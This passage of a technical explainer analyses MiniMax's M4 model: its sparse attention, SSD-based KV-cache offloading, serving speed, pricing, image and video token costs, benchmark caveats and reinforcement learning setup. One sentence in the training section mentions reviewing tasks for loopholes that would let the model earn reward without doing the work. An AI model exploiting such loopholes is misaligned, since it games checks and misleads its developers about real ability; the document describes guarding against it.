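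A loss is most likely to appear in tasks that need many lookups in sequence or information from the entire context, such as following chains of variables or counting words. A conclusive test would train two otherwise identical models, one with MSA and one with MSA2, and compare them on such tasks at several lengths up to a million tokens. M4's general benchmark scores cannot replace this comparison, because M4 has six times as many parameters as M3, and a larger model can score higher even if its attention misses more.

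## Keeping the context on solid-state drives

For each new token, a layer of M4 reads only 0.2 per cent of a million-token cache. The server cannot delete the rest because, as Park explains, the selected blocks keep changing over a conversation with many turns. An agent may read a configuration file at the start of a job, not use it for two hundred steps and then need one line of it to explain an error. If the server had deleted that block, the model could no longer find the line.

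MiniMax therefore moved the idle part to cheaper storage. It built MFlashKV, which keeps the complete KV cache on solid-state drives (SSDs) and copies blocks into HBM when a layer needs them. A fast PCIe 5.0 drive reads only about 14 GB per second, while an Ascend 950DT reads about 4 TB per second from its HBM. Under full attention, the server would have to fetch all 17.4 GB of a million-token cache for every new token, which would take one drive more than a second. Sparse attention cuts the amount fetched per token to a few dozen megabytes.

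### What stays in HBM

HBM holds the compressed index of every active session, which consists of the merged keys that the indexer searches. It also holds each session's first block and most recent blocks, and a cache of older blocks that the model reads often. All other keys and values are only on the drives, which can be in the same server or elsewhere on the network.

The index has to stay because the indexer reads all of it for every token:

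| Part of the cache, at 8 bits per number | Size for a million tokens | Read for each new token | Main location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index keys | 2.2 GB | 2.2 GB | HBM |
| Keys and values | 17.4 GB | 0.036 GB | SSD |

At 100 tokens per second, reading the index from storage would take more than fifteen fast drives for a single user. The first block is worth keeping in HBM because nearly every query selects it, at least in the earlier version of MSA. The newest block is worth keeping there too, because it changes with every token until it holds 16.

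With this division, a user with a full window needs 2.2 GB of HBM, plus space for some often-read blocks, compared with 19.6 GB if everything were in HBM. The same memory could then serve up to nine times as many such users, or up to five times as many if the index keys take 16 bits per number.

M3 would have gained much less from such a system. Its three full-attention layers read their entire cache for every token, about 3 GB at a million tokens and 8 bits per number, so that cache would have had to stay in HBM. Its sparse layers could read up to 120 MB per token, because each of the four groups of heads selects its own blocks. These layers also select blocks only when they need them, which leaves no time to fetch them.

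### One decoding step

Suppose the model is writing a token and has reached layer 28. The indexer scores the context and selects 128 blocks for layer 30. MFlashKV compares this list with the blocks already in HBM and plans reads only for the missing ones. The program on the AI chip sends these read requests to the drives, and the chip computes layers 28 and 29 while the drives fetch the data. Attention in layer 30 starts once all 128 blocks are in HBM. By then, layer 29 has selected the blocks for layer 31.

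At 100 tokens per second, and with one token per pass through the network, the model has 10 milliseconds for 68 layers, or about 150 microseconds per layer. The system therefore has about 300 microseconds over two layers to score the context, select the blocks and read them. A flash drive typically takes 50 to 100 microseconds to answer a small read request, so this is enough time as long as the drives are not overloaded. If the system requested each layer's blocks only when that layer needed them, it would have to wait for the drive at every layer. Waits of 80 microseconds per layer would add 5.4 milliseconds to every token and reduce the speed from 100 to about 65 tokens per second.

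The AI chip sends the read requests itself because there are so many of them. In an ordinary server, the main processor (CPU) handles all access to the drives. Without any blocks in HBM, one token would need 68 × 128 = 8,704 reads, or about 870,000 reads per second for one user at 100 tokens per second. A CPU that had to pass on each request and coordinate with the AI chip every time would become the bottleneck. On the Ascend 950DT, the chip's vector units send the requests in batches straight to the drives in the same machine, according to 金融界's *MiniMax(00100)开源MFlashKV* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site.

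The size of a block also affects the number of reads. A drive reads whole pages, here of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes). At 8 bits per number, a block of 16 tokens fills one page exactly and is the smallest block that wastes none of the data read. A block of eight tokens would waste half of each page, and a block of 20 tokens would need two pages and waste over a third of them. Blocks of 128 tokens, as in M3, would fill eight pages without waste and need only an eighth as many requests for the same amount of data. That would reduce the load on the drives but make the selection coarser.

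If a block arrives late, attention has to wait for it, which delays the token but doesn't change the answer. The chip computes each layer for a whole batch of users at once, so one late block can delay all of them.

### How much data the drives must deliver

The worst case is a token for which none of the selected blocks are in HBM:

$$68\ \text{layers}\times128\ \text{blocks}\times4{,}096\ \text{bytes}\approx 36\ \text{MB per token}$$

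At 100 tokens per second, that is 3.6 GB per second for one user, about a quarter of what a fast drive can deliver. The amount hardly depends on context length, since each layer reads 128 blocks whether it chooses them from 100,000 tokens or a million.

In practice, some of the blocks are already in HBM. If $h$ is their share, the drives have to deliver

$$3.6\times(1-h)\ \text{GB per second}$$

for each user. MiniMax reports that one Ascend 950DT produces 1,589 tokens per second when each user gets 100, so one chip serves about 16 users. The table shows what the drives would have to deliver at that rate:

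| Share of blocks found in HBM | Per user | Per chip | Reads per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 GB/s | 57 GB/s | 13.8 million |
| 50% | 1.8 GB/s | 28 GB/s | 6.9 million |
| 90% | 0.36 GB/s | 5.7 GB/s | 1.4 million |
| 99% | 0.04 GB/s | 0.6 GB/s | 0.14 million |

If nothing were kept in HBM, each chip would need at least four fast drives, but with 90 per cent in HBM it would use less than half the bandwidth of one drive.

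M4's share is probably high, because a model tends to need much the same blocks from one token to the next. If M4 matched the 84 per cent overlap measured in the OasisKV experiments on a small model, keeping only the last token's blocks in HBM would reduce the traffic to about 0.6 GB per second per user. The actual traffic could be higher, because M4 selects more and smaller blocks, which may change faster, or lower, because MFlashKV can keep often-read blocks from much further back than the last token.

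### The comparison with an all-HBM server

MiniMax measured how fetching from SSDs affects performance by replaying 768 sessions at the same time, once with MFlashKV and once with the whole cache in HBM. According to TechNode's *MiniMax open-sources MFlashKV, shifting AI inference cache from HBM to SSDs* (2026), the SSD version reached 99.3 per cent of the HBM version's throughput. The median time per output token was 14.2 milliseconds in both, or about 70 tokens per second for each session.

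Throughput is more informative than the median because late reads would appear in the slowest tokens, which the median doesn't measure. Even if 90 per cent of the blocks were in HBM, producing one token for each of 768 sessions would take about 670,000 reads. A delay that affected only one read in 100,000 would occur several times in nearly every round. Throughput includes all the waiting, so a loss of 0.7 per cent means that late reads were rare or that the two-layer head start absorbed most of them.

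The test supports MiniMax's statement that MFlashKV adds little or no overhead, but it does not measure the system's main benefit, which comes when the sessions no longer fit in HBM. The all-HBM server had to hold all 768 caches, so the test covers only a load that both versions could handle. With more sessions, an all-HBM server has to either make some users wait or discard their caches and recompute them, while the SSD version can keep adding sessions until their indexes fill the HBM. According to 金融界, this higher limit on simultaneous requests is how MFlashKV raises a decoding server's output in agent work.

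### Speed on Huawei's chips

The figure of 1,589 tokens per second covers decoding only, according to 中国宁波网's *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (2026), a reprint of a report by the state news agency Xinhua. MiniMax runs prefill and decoding on separate machines, and MFlashKV fetches blocks on the decoding side. The figure therefore doesn't measure how long a user waits while the model processes a million tokens of input.

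Throughput per chip also depends on how fast each user's answer has to be. With a larger batch, the chip produces more tokens in total, but each user gets them more slowly. Operators therefore plot throughput against speed per user, and MiniMax's comparison covers one point on that curve, 100 tokens per second per user. At that speed, M4 on the 950DT has three times the throughput of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 on NVIDIA's GB300, which would put K3.1 at about 530 tokens per second per chip.

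Park notes, however, that above about 130 tokens per second per user, M4's curve falls below those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on the GB300. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) describes the result as a match with rival models on NVIDIA's chip, which suggests that K3.1 is the most favourable comparison for M4. The 950DT's slower memory probably explains part of the drop. At higher speeds, the chip has to read the weights more often per second and shares each reading among fewer users. It also has less time to hide the SSD reads, about 230 microseconds for two layers at 130 tokens per second.

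Current users get speeds close to the one at which the curves cross. *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), a hands-on test by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, found an average of about 120 tokens per second in MiniMax's coding agent.

MiniMax says the 950DT has half the HBM capacity of the GB300 and 13 per cent of its computing power, and attributes the throughput to M4's architecture. That is plausible, because a chip with less memory and less computing power could hardly be three times as fast with the same model. But the comparison changes the model, the chip and the serving software, so it cannot separate their effects. 钛媒体's *M4给MiniMax续命*, an analysis on a Chinese business site, also warns against treating the result as proof that Chinese chips have overtaken foreign ones under equal conditions. Running M4 on both chips would show how much is due to the hardware, and others will be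 able to do so once MiniMax publishes the weights.

The GB300 figures come from InferenceX, a public benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. InferenceX has included long agent sessions since August 2026, when *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a coding test with many turns and contexts of up to a million tokens. In that test, the server can skip prefill for more than 95 per cent of the input by reusing the KV cache from earlier requests. This percentage is unrelated to the share of selected blocks in HBM.

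MiniMax states the threefold lead without a context length, and for a long-context model this is an important omission. The index shows why. If all 16 users on a chip had a million tokens each, the chip would have to read

$$1{,}589\times2.2\ \text{GB}\approx3.5\ \text{TB per second}$$

of index keys. That is nearly nine-tenths of the 950DT's memory bandwidth, before the chip has read any weights. With 16-bit index keys, it would be more than the chip can deliver. Speculative decoding would reduce the load, because the chip could read the index once to check several tokens. At 128,000 tokens per user, the index would take only about 0.45 TB per second. The reported speed is therefore easy to explain for contexts of ordinary length, but it is not evidence that M4 reaches the same speed with a full window.

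Memory capacity is less of a problem. Sixteen full windows would need about 313 GB with everything in HBM, more than twice what a 950DT has, but with MFlashKV their indexes need 35 GB. At a million tokens, the remaining limit is how fast the chip can search the index.

### The open-source release and the 99.4 per cent saving

MiniMax released MFlashKV's code and a technical report on 7 December 2026, four days after the model. TechNode reports that the code is under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and runs on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. The main part of the release is the engine that lets the AI chip read and write cache blocks on remote drives. Other developers can use MFlashKV without M4, but only with a model that uses sparse attention and determines early enough which blocks it will read.

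The day before, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had said that SSD capacity can be unlimited, and that in theory this could almost allow MiniMax to train an infinitely large language model, according to 东方财富网's *KV缓存成本大砍99%！Minimax开源MFlashKV 国产SSD成关键角色* (2026). This is an overstatement, because the weights stay in HBM even though MFlashKV makes more room for them by moving the cache out. The index also stays in HBM, and it grows with every token of context.

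Chinese news reports on the release put the saving at 99.4 per cent of the cost of the KV cache. The number compares the price of a gigabyte in the two kinds of storage. MiniMax estimates $1.25 for an SSD and $220 for HBM, and 1.25 is 0.6 per cent of 220. Since part of the cache stays in HBM, the saving on a whole session is smaller:

| Storage for one million-token context | All in HBM | With MFlashKV |
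|---|---|---|
| Keys and values, 17.4 GB | $3,830 | $22 |
| Index keys, 2.2 GB | $479 | $479 |
| Total | $4,309 | $501 |

The saving in this example is 88 per cent, though keeping the often-read blocks in HBM would lower it slightly. The index is only a ninth of the data but accounts for almost all the remaining cost. With 16-bit index keys, the saving would be 80 per cent. Price per gigabyte also leaves out speed, and an operator may have to buy several drives per chip to get enough bandwidth, even if one would have enough space. These figures cover only the cost of storing the context. The cost of running M4 also includes the chips' computing power, the HBM for the weights, and electricity.

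### The price of a long context

M3 costs more per token when the input exceeds 512,000 tokens. For M4, MiniMax lists one rate for new input and one for cached input. If these rates apply across the whole window, filling it costs 80 cents the first time and 5 cents each time the server can reuse the cache.

M4's design makes a uniform price easier to offer. M3 needs about 50 billion operations for a token near the start of a text and 206 billion for the millionth, about four times as many. M4 needs about 148 billion near the start and 218 billion at the end, an increase of less than half. A user with a long context also takes up much less HBM than with M3, which leaves room for more users.

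The cached rate matters most for agents. One hundred calls with 500,000 tokens of history each use 50 million input tokens, which cost $2.50 at the cached rate and would cost $40 at the full rate. The lower rate is possible only if the server still has the cache when the next call arrives, and an agent may spend minutes waiting for a program to finish. Storing the keys and values for 500,000 tokens during that wait takes 8.7 GB, which by MiniMax's estimates is $11 worth of SSD or $1,900 worth of HBM.

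Pricing had already caused MiniMax trouble with M3. 钛媒体 reports that MiniMax launched M3 at about twice the price of its predecessor, M2.7, then roughly halved the price a week later. 爱范儿 says M4 is priced like "Flash" models, the small, cheap versions that many developers sell alongside their largest models.

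## Images and video: what M4 takes in, and how that was tested

M4 accepts text, images and video, and outputs only text. Park describes a single model that processes all three. Artificial Analysis's *MiniMax-M4* (2026), a page by an independent testing firm, lists only text and images as inputs. That list is probably incomplete, because MiniMax's two previous multimodal models already accept video. MiniMax's *Create Chat Completion*, API documentation from before M4's release, covers image and video input for M3.1-Flash, and MiniMax's *Chat Completions API (OpenAI-compatible)* does the same for M3.

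M4 does not seem to accept audio. M3's API accepts text, images and video but has no input type for sound. Users can set a video's resolution and frame rate, but there is no setting for the soundtrack. M3 therefore appears to process only the video's frames, and M4 has the same three input types. A user asking about a recorded lecture would have to supply a transcript as well.

MiniMax sells models for making pictures and sound separately from its language models. Its website lists H3 for video, H3 Image for images and Speech 2.8 for speech, and there is also a music model. M4 made the films and games that appeared around its launch by writing code that describes shapes, lights and camera movements, which a web browser turns into pictures. *重回牌桌，手握王炸，MiniMax用M4打了翻身仗* (2026), a hands-on test by the Chinese technology site 智东西, included a "Code to Video" task showing a journey from human tissue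 down to single atoms.

A video generator like H3 produces pixels directly, whereas a scene made of code can react to the player, and the user can change it by editing a line. This method works best for things that are easy to build from geometry. 爱范儿 had M4 build a flying taxi in New York, a steam train with matching sound effects and a Chinese palace above the clouds, all without external images or models. M4 was weakest at people, whose faces lacked detail.

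### From an added encoder to native multimodality

MiniMax released its first large model with image input, MiniMax-VL-01, in January 2025 together with the language model Text-01. MiniMax first trained Text-01 on text. It then attached a vision encoder (a 303-million-parameter network that turns images into vectors) and a small network that converted these vectors into a form the language model could use. Finally, it trained the combined model on images and text so that the parts would work together.

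*Open-Weights Coding Leader* notes that M2, which came later that year, read only text. Subscribers who used its successor, M2.7, for programming got a separate tool called `understand_image`, according to MiniMax's documentation index from the time. Since M2.7 couldn't read images, the tool had to describe them in words. If the description left out the colour of a button, M2.7 could get that detail only by calling the tool again.

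M3 took images and video directly as input. According to MiniMax's model card, it had "mixed-modality training from the very first step". Native multimodality here means that the developer trains the model on text, images and video together from the start, instead of adding vision to a finished text model. MiniMax also calls M4 natively multimodal. A natively multimodal model can still have a vision encoder, as both M3 and M4 do.

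NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M3*, a page of software documentation, describes the language part of M3 as having a "MiniMax-M2.7 backbone". The phrase more likely refers to the general design, though it could mean that MiniMax started from a finished text model, which would contradict this history. M2 has 62 layers with 48 query heads each, and M3 has 60 layers with 64 each, so MiniMax could not have copied the weights from one to the other without major changes.

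There are good reasons to expect early mixing to help. When images are added to a finished text model, the connecting network has to translate them into representations the model learned from text alone, and later training on images can damage what the model has learned about text. A model trained on both from the start can form representations that suit both. However, image data then uses computing power throughout training, including the early part, when the model is still learning basic language.

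MiniMax says that mixed training gives M3 "deeper semantic fusion", but the model card has no comparison to support this. Lai and colleagues trained every version in their sparse-attention experiments on mixed data, so those experiments don't provide a comparison either.

Moonshot AI tested when to introduce images in training for Kimi K2.5, an earlier model in its Kimi series, keeping the total amounts of text and image data fixed. Adding a small share of images from the start worked somewhat better than adding a large share near the end. But with a fixed amount of image data, a later start means a larger share, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of concentration. It supports a modest advantage for early mixing, but we can't infer from it how much M4 gains.

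### How an image becomes part of the text

M4's vision encoder is a vision transformer (ViT), a Transformer that processes pieces of an image instead of words. The best public description of MiniMax's design is for M3. According to Hugging Face's *MiniMax-M3-VL*, the documentation of a widely used software library, M3 handles an image as follows:

1. The software cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. For video, a patch can also extend over several consecutive frames.
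2. The encoder's layers let the patches exchange information. They use rotary position embedding, as the language model does, but with separate rotations for time, height and width, so the encoder knows where and when each patch belongs.
3. A component called the patch merger combines neighbouring patches into one vector, which reduces the number of tokens.

The resulting vectors take the image's place in the sequence, between the vectors of the surrounding words. In M4, each vector has 7,168 numbers, whether it comes from a word or an image. Park's diagram of M4 shows text and image vectors going through the same attention and expert layers. The language model can therefore relate a word in the question to part of a picture with the same attention it uses between two words.

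TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026), an entry in a software directory, puts M4's vision encoder at 631 million parameters. A directory is a weak source for such a number, but the number is plausible. NVIDIA's documentation gives M3's encoder 32 layers. Encoders of that depth usually work with vectors of 1,280 numbers, and each layer then has about $12\times1280^2$ parameters, four square matrices for attention and the equivalent of eight for the feed-forward step:

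$$32\times12\times1280^2\approx629\text{ million}$$

The remaining two million would cover the patch vectors and other small parts. If the directory is right, M4's encoder is probably the same size as M3's and twice the size of VL-01's. It would make up 0.02 per cent of M4's parameters. The encoder describes the patches, and the far larger language model does most of the reasoning about them.

Park gives the figure of four experts per layer only for *text* tokens, so image tokens may use a different number. That would make sense, because neighbouring parts of an image often contain much the same information and may need less computation. But Park's wording alone is not enough to conclude that M4 does this.

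### How many tokens an image takes

For M3, the user can choose between three levels of detail. MiniMax gives rough numbers of tokens for each:

| Detail setting | Usual number of tokens per image | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few hundred | About 600 |
| Default | 1,000 to 3,000 | About 5,000 |
| High | Several thousand | 15,000 or more |

These numbers fit a simple rule of one token for every 28 by 28 pixels, which is what a model gets if its patches are 14 pixels wide and it merges them in groups of two by two. NVIDIA gives 2,016 by 2,016 pixels as M3's largest image size. That is 72 by 72 squares of 28 pixels, or 5,184 tokens, close to the upper end of the default setting. The rule is an inference from M3's figures, and M4 may count differently. For an image of width $w$ and height $h$, it gives

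$$\text{tokens}\approx\frac{w\times h}{784}$$

| Image | Size in pixels | Tokens | Number that fits in a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest size for M3 | 336 × 336 | 144 | 6,944 |
| Full-HD screenshot | 1,920 × 1,080 | 2,645 | 378 |
| Scanned A4 page at 150 dots per inch | 1,240 × 1,754 | 2,774 | 360 |
| Largest size NVIDIA lists for M3 | 2,016 × 2,016 | 5,184 | 192 |
| 12-megapixel photo at full size | 4,000 × 3,000 | 15,306 | 65 |

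An example in MiniMax's documentation allows a rough check of the rule. A request with a portrait photo and a one-line question took 1,366 input tokens, while a one-line question without an image took 172. The photo therefore used about 1,200 tokens, which under the rule corresponds to an image of roughly 970 by 970 pixels.

A page that takes 400 tokens as text takes almost seven times as many when scanned, so M4's context window holds about 2,500 pages of text but only 360 scans. A scan preserves tables, handwriting and layout, so the extra tokens are often worth it. For plain printed text, extracting the words first saves tokens.

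Lowering the detail saves tokens but can make small text unreadable. To fit a full-HD screenshot into 600 tokens, the software has to shrink it to about 914 by 514 pixels, which reduces letters 12 pixels high to less than six.

The number of tokens per image matters most when an agent operates a computer, because it usually takes a new screenshot after every action. At 2,645 tokens each, 378 screenshots fill M4's window, not counting the agent's reasoning. M2's window of about 200,000 tokens would have been full after 77. Each screenshot also adds about 52 MB to the KV cache in 8-bit storage, based on M4's memory figures.

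### How much video fits in the window

A video is a series of images, so its token count depends on how many frames the model gets and how large they are. M3's API takes one frame per second unless the user chooses another rate, between one frame every five seconds and five frames per second. The 28-pixel rule gives the following for one minute of video:

| Frame size | Tokens per frame | One frame every 5 seconds | 1 frame per second | 5 frames per second |
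|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 × 360 | 294 | 3,528 | 17,640 | 88,200 |
| 1,280 × 720 | 1,176 | 14,112 | 70,560 | 352,800 |

At one frame per second, a million tokens would hold about 57 minutes of the smaller frames or 14 minutes of the larger ones. The window would hold more than four and a half hours at one small frame every five seconds, but less than three minutes at five large frames per second. The encoder's patches extend across time, so it may combine every two frames into one set of tokens, in which case twice as much video would fit.

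The smaller frame size fits better with what is known about M3. NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* (2026), a page for developers trying the model, describes it as suitable for videos of up to 30 minutes. At one frame per second, that is 1,800 frames. M3's guaranteed window of 512,000 tokens allows about 284 tokens per frame, almost exactly the number for a frame of 640 by 360 pixels. M4's window is about twice as long, so at the same rate it should hold nearly an hour of video.

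M3's API also limits file size. It accepts videos of up to 50 MB by link or inside a request, and up to 512 MB if the user uploads the file first. At 512 MB, a 30-minute video can average about 2.3 megabits per second, which is adequate for small frames, but a two-hour film would have to be heavily compressed.

Sampling fewer frames per second saves tokens but can miss short events. At one frame per second, the model may never see something that lasts half a second, such as a ball touching a line. A larger context window doesn't help, because the missed moment never reaches the model. Sampling at five frames per second uses five times as many tokens for the same footage. For a long recording, it makes sense to send all of it at a low rate first, then send the important part again at a higher rate.

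At M4's price of $0.80 per million input tokens, a minute of video sampled as small frames at the default rate would cost 1.4 cents, and a full-HD screenshot would cost about 0.2 cents.

### Sparse attention on pictures

M4's sparse attention also applies to image tokens. For each new token M4 generates, each layer attends to 2,048 earlier tokens. A full-HD screenshot takes up 2,645 tokens, so a single layer can attend to only part of it at each step.

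The shape of those parts depends on the order of the tokens. If they run row by row, one of M4's 16-token blocks covers a strip 448 pixels wide and 28 pixels high, which suits a menu entry or a line of print. An M3 block has 128 tokens and would cover almost two full rows of the same screenshot, most of which would be irrelevant to the question. The smaller blocks should make M4 better at finding one label on a crowded screen.

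They are less suited to large objects. A square object 560 pixels wide takes up 20 rows of 20 tokens. No row fits into a single block, so the layer needs at least 40 of its 128 blocks to read the whole object. The vision encoder reduces this problem because its layers have already let the patches exchange information, so the vector for one part of a face can also carry information about the rest.

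The limit is tighter for video. At 294 tokens per frame, the 2,048 tokens M4 selects amount to about seven full frames, out of about 3,400 in a full window. That is enough to find one scene, but counting how often a door opens in an hour of security footage is much harder because the answer depends on frames from the whole recording. Counting words in a long text is hard for the same reason, though there M4 can at least search for the exact words. M4 could still solve such tasks by noting events one after another in its reasoning, since it makes a new selection for each token.

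### Tests of documents and computer use

MiniMax makes strong claims about M4's visual abilities. Its *Forge V2.0* (2026), a post about the system it used for M4's reinforcement learning, says that M4 outperformed all earlier open-weight models in multimodal reasoning. The launch post places M4 at the front of Chinese and open models in computer use. Neither claim compares M4 with the leading closed models.

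Artificial Analysis's overall index is an outside measurement of M4, but little of it tests vision. M4 scored 47 on the index, which combines nine tests. Only one of them, GDP.pdf, is mainly about documents, and the other eight cover areas such as programming, general knowledge and physics. A model could read documents badly and still get a similar score.

OSWorld, the best-known test of computer use, gives a model tasks on a real desktop, such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet. The model receives screenshots and responds with mouse clicks and keystrokes, and a program checks at the end whether the files and settings are correct. This tests vision because a model that misjudges the position of a button clicks on the wrong thing.

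MiniMax's comparison table includes a score for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, but Park points out that this score comes from a different set of tasks. The gap between the two models in that row therefore doesn't reliably show which is better, since a weaker model can score higher if its tasks are easier. A fair comparison would need to give both models the same tasks and the same step limit.

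In its own test, 爱范儿 had M4 edit photos in Adobe's Lightroom Classic. Many programs give agents a text list of their buttons and menus through the operating system's accessibility functions. Lightroom exposes almost none of this, so M4 had to work from the screen image alone. It first applied preset edits to one photo at a time. After several rounds it found this too slow, went back to the library view and used a function that applies a preset to many photos at once. The job took 16 minutes, including the export.

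Two weeks earlier, the same reviewer had DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash edit the same number of photos, which it did one by one in 40 minutes. The difference came mainly from M4's better method rather than better vision, though M4 did have to read the screen well enough to find the function. Each model made only one attempt, and V4.1 Flash belongs to DeepSeek's smaller and cheaper line.

### Code Arena and the look of the results

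Many of the most striking results for M4 concern how its programs look, but making good-looking programs is a different skill from understanding images. A model can write a beautiful web page from a text description without processing any images, although being able to check screenshots of its work helps.

Code Arena, a public ranking by the company Arena, measures this skill. A user describes a website or an application, two models each build it, and the user votes for the better version without knowing which model made it. The ranking combines users' votes into a score for each model.

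At launch, M4's score came from an automatic grader. Park notes that MiniMax's table lists this AutoEval score next to rivals' scores from human votes. An automatic grader can predict votes well on average and still be inaccurate for a particular style. For example, it might give high scores to elaborate animations that users find distracting. This is a real concern for M4 because its designs tend to be elaborate.

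橘AI's *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (2026), a review based on two days of testing, reports that M4 ranks first among open models in Arena's agent and code rankings. It does not say whether M4's code ranking is now based on human votes. Until it is, that ranking is weaker evidence for M4 than for the models around it.

The same reviewer had M4 and other models design web pages. M4's designs showed much better taste than those of DeepSeek's Flash model and better taste than those of OpenAI's Sol, but were clearly behind those of Google's Neon and Anthropic's Fable. M4 also tended to add effects. It added an animated sunrise to a podcast website, and for a very simple task it drew an orange in code, with lighting. The reviewer's main complaint was speed, as even a web page usually took ten minutes or more.

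Other testers compared M4 with rivals on larger projects:

| Task | Tester | M4 | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing game | 橘AI | Better than Sol, worse than Opus 5.5 | – |
| Beach volleyball game in pixel style | A user quoted by 智东西 | 89 minutes, $1.97 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 51 minutes, $12.28 |
| Film of a gingerbread man, from dough to oven | A user quoted by 智东西 | Showed every stage | Opus 5.6: only a few lumps of dough |
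| Stadium with a view from every seat | 爱范儿 | 1.5 hours | A Chinese model of similar size: 3.5 hours |

The stadium is the most demanding of these. 爱范儿 asked for part of a ticket website that lets buyers see the pitch from any seat. One copy of M4 did the work while a second advised it and looked for mistakes. The result had nearly 50,000 seats, 22 moving players and more than 7,000 lines of code. At one point the row in front blocked the view from the seats, and M4 found and corrected the error without help.

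These examples show that M4 can build complex visual programs at a low price, but they are poor evidence of how often it succeeds. Each is a single attempt, the testers chose the tasks, and people share impressive results more readily than dull ones. 智东西 and 爱范儿 also had access before the release. The gingerbread film shows how a single attempt can mislead. Opus 5.6 produced a few lumps of dough, but it is one of the strongest models for programming, so this was more likely a failed run than its normal standard.

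### Long video

The reviewers tested what M4 could build and operate, but they did not report asking it what happened in a long video. MiniMax's launch post lists video production, but not video understanding, among M4's strengths. The 30-minute figure in NVIDIA's description of M3 describes an intended use, not a test result.

The closest evidence is the good video results of Lai and colleagues' test models, but those models used the first version of MSA, not M4's MSA2. A useful test would give M4 recordings of five minutes, half an hour and an hour, all at the same frame rate, and have it both find single moments and give counts over the whole recording. If M4 found the moments but its counts got worse with length, block selection would be the likely cause. If it also missed the moments, the frame rate or the vision encoder could be the cause.

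## How M4 was trained and tested on long tasks

An attention layer that can search a million tokens is useful only if the model has learned what to look for. Models usually learn this in two phases. In pre-training, the developer moves from short texts to longer ones, as MiniMax did with Text-01. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. How MiniMax divided M4's pre-training between text lengths is unclear, but much more is known about its reinforcement learning, which used a million-token context window.

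### Reinforcement learning with a million-token window

MiniMax used a fifth as much computation for M4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training. According to 橘AI, the model was still improving when the reinforcement learning ended, and MiniMax wants to raise the proportion to 50 per cent.

MiniMax ran the training on software called Forge. It used the first version to train M2.5, a successor of M2, and describes that work in the post *Forge*. Forge connects through a standard interface to agent programs, the software around a model that carries out its tool calls and puts together each new request. An agent program also controls how much of the history the model receives, so a model trained with many such programs has to cope with different ways of handling a long history. The second version extends this training to models of M4's size, contexts of a million tokens and clusters of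 10,000 chips, according to MiniMax's post on Forge V2.0.

Learning from a million-token run takes a lot of memory. The training software has to go back through the whole run, and it needs intermediate results from every layer to do so. Each of M4's 68 layers takes in 7,168 numbers per token. Even if the software keeps only these inputs, at 16 bits per number, and recomputes everything else, one run needs

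$$68\times7{,}168\times2\ \text{bytes}\times10^6\approx975\ \text{GB}$$

That would fill the HBM of almost seven Ascend 950DTs before any weights were stored. The software therefore has to split a single run across several chips or keep part of the data elsewhere.

Long runs also take hours, and something often breaks in that time. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run programs safely, and MiniMax writes of "million-scale sandboxes". If each sandbox failed once in a thousand hours on average, a million of them would produce a thousand failures an hour, and about one in 42 day-long tasks would be interrupted. MiniMax says that these failures no longer interrupt training, because the sandboxes, the clusters and the training software can all recover from them. This took a lot of work, and 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰复盘MiniMax一年* (2026), a report from an event for MiniMax's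 partners, says the company rebuilt about 80 per cent of its infrastructure in a year.

Tasks also vary in length, from minutes to many hours. If the software waits for the slowest run before each update, most chips sit idle, but if it trains on whatever finishes first, the model learns mainly from short tasks. The first version of Forge already scheduled runs asynchronously, so training continued while some runs were unfinished, and MiniMax designed the schedule to preserve the intended mix of tasks.

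### Learning from runs by an older version of the model

Asynchronous training has a side effect. By the time a long run ends, the software may have updated the model many times, so the run shows what an older version would have done. M4's training corrects for this with CISPO, a method that MiniMax introduced with M1. In simplified form, training tries to increase

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min(r_{i,t},\,c)\;A_i\,\log \pi(y_{i,t})$$

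Here $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token the model wrote in run $i$, $T_i$ is the number of tokens it wrote in that run, and $\pi$ is the current model's probability for the token. $A_i$ is positive if the run did better than other attempts at the same task and negative if it did worse. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is $\pi$ divided by the older version's probability for the same token, and the software treats it as a fixed weight.

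The ratio can be very large. If the older version gave a token a probability of 1 per cent and the current one gives it 20 per cent, the token would count 20 times as much as one whose probability has not changed. A run with hundreds of thousands of tokens is likely to contain some like this, and they could dominate the update. The cap $c$ prevents that. With a cap of 2, the token in the example would count only twice as much.

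The fraction at the front also matters for long runs because it divides by the total number of tokens in all the runs, which gives each token the same basic weight. If the software first averaged each run separately, a token in a run of 100,000 tokens would count only a hundredth as much as one in a run of 1,000, and the model would learn little from any single decision in a long task. *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*, a detailed account of the technical report published by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, lists balancing long and short runs as one of CISPO's purposes.

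CISPO cannot correct a wrong reward, and a long run usually gets a single reward at the end, which applies to every decision in it. According to 雷峰网, MiniMax builds each task from a description, an environment and a program that checks the result. Before a task is used in training, separate roles write it, solve it independently and review it. This is meant to catch checks that are too lenient, checks that reject valid solutions, and loopholes that would let the model earn a reward without doing the work. Some tasks start from a saved copy of a user's workspace, with the user's permission. These are useful practice for long contexts because the model has to understand a half-finished project before changing anything.

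MiniMax also made generating the runs more efficient by using 4-bit numbers. At 4 bits each, M4's parameters would take about 1.4 TB instead of 2.7 TB at 8 bits, which leaves more memory free. But reinforcement learning changes each parameter only slightly, and rounding can erase the change. In a common 4-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1.5. If training raises a parameter from 1 to 1.01, ordinary rounding returns it to 1, and the model that generates the runs never changes. One of MiniMax's remedies is to round at random, so that 1.01 has a 2 per cent chance of becoming 1.5 and otherwise becomes 1. The average is then correct, and across billions of parameters part of the change is preserved.

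### Fewer turns as well as fewer tokens

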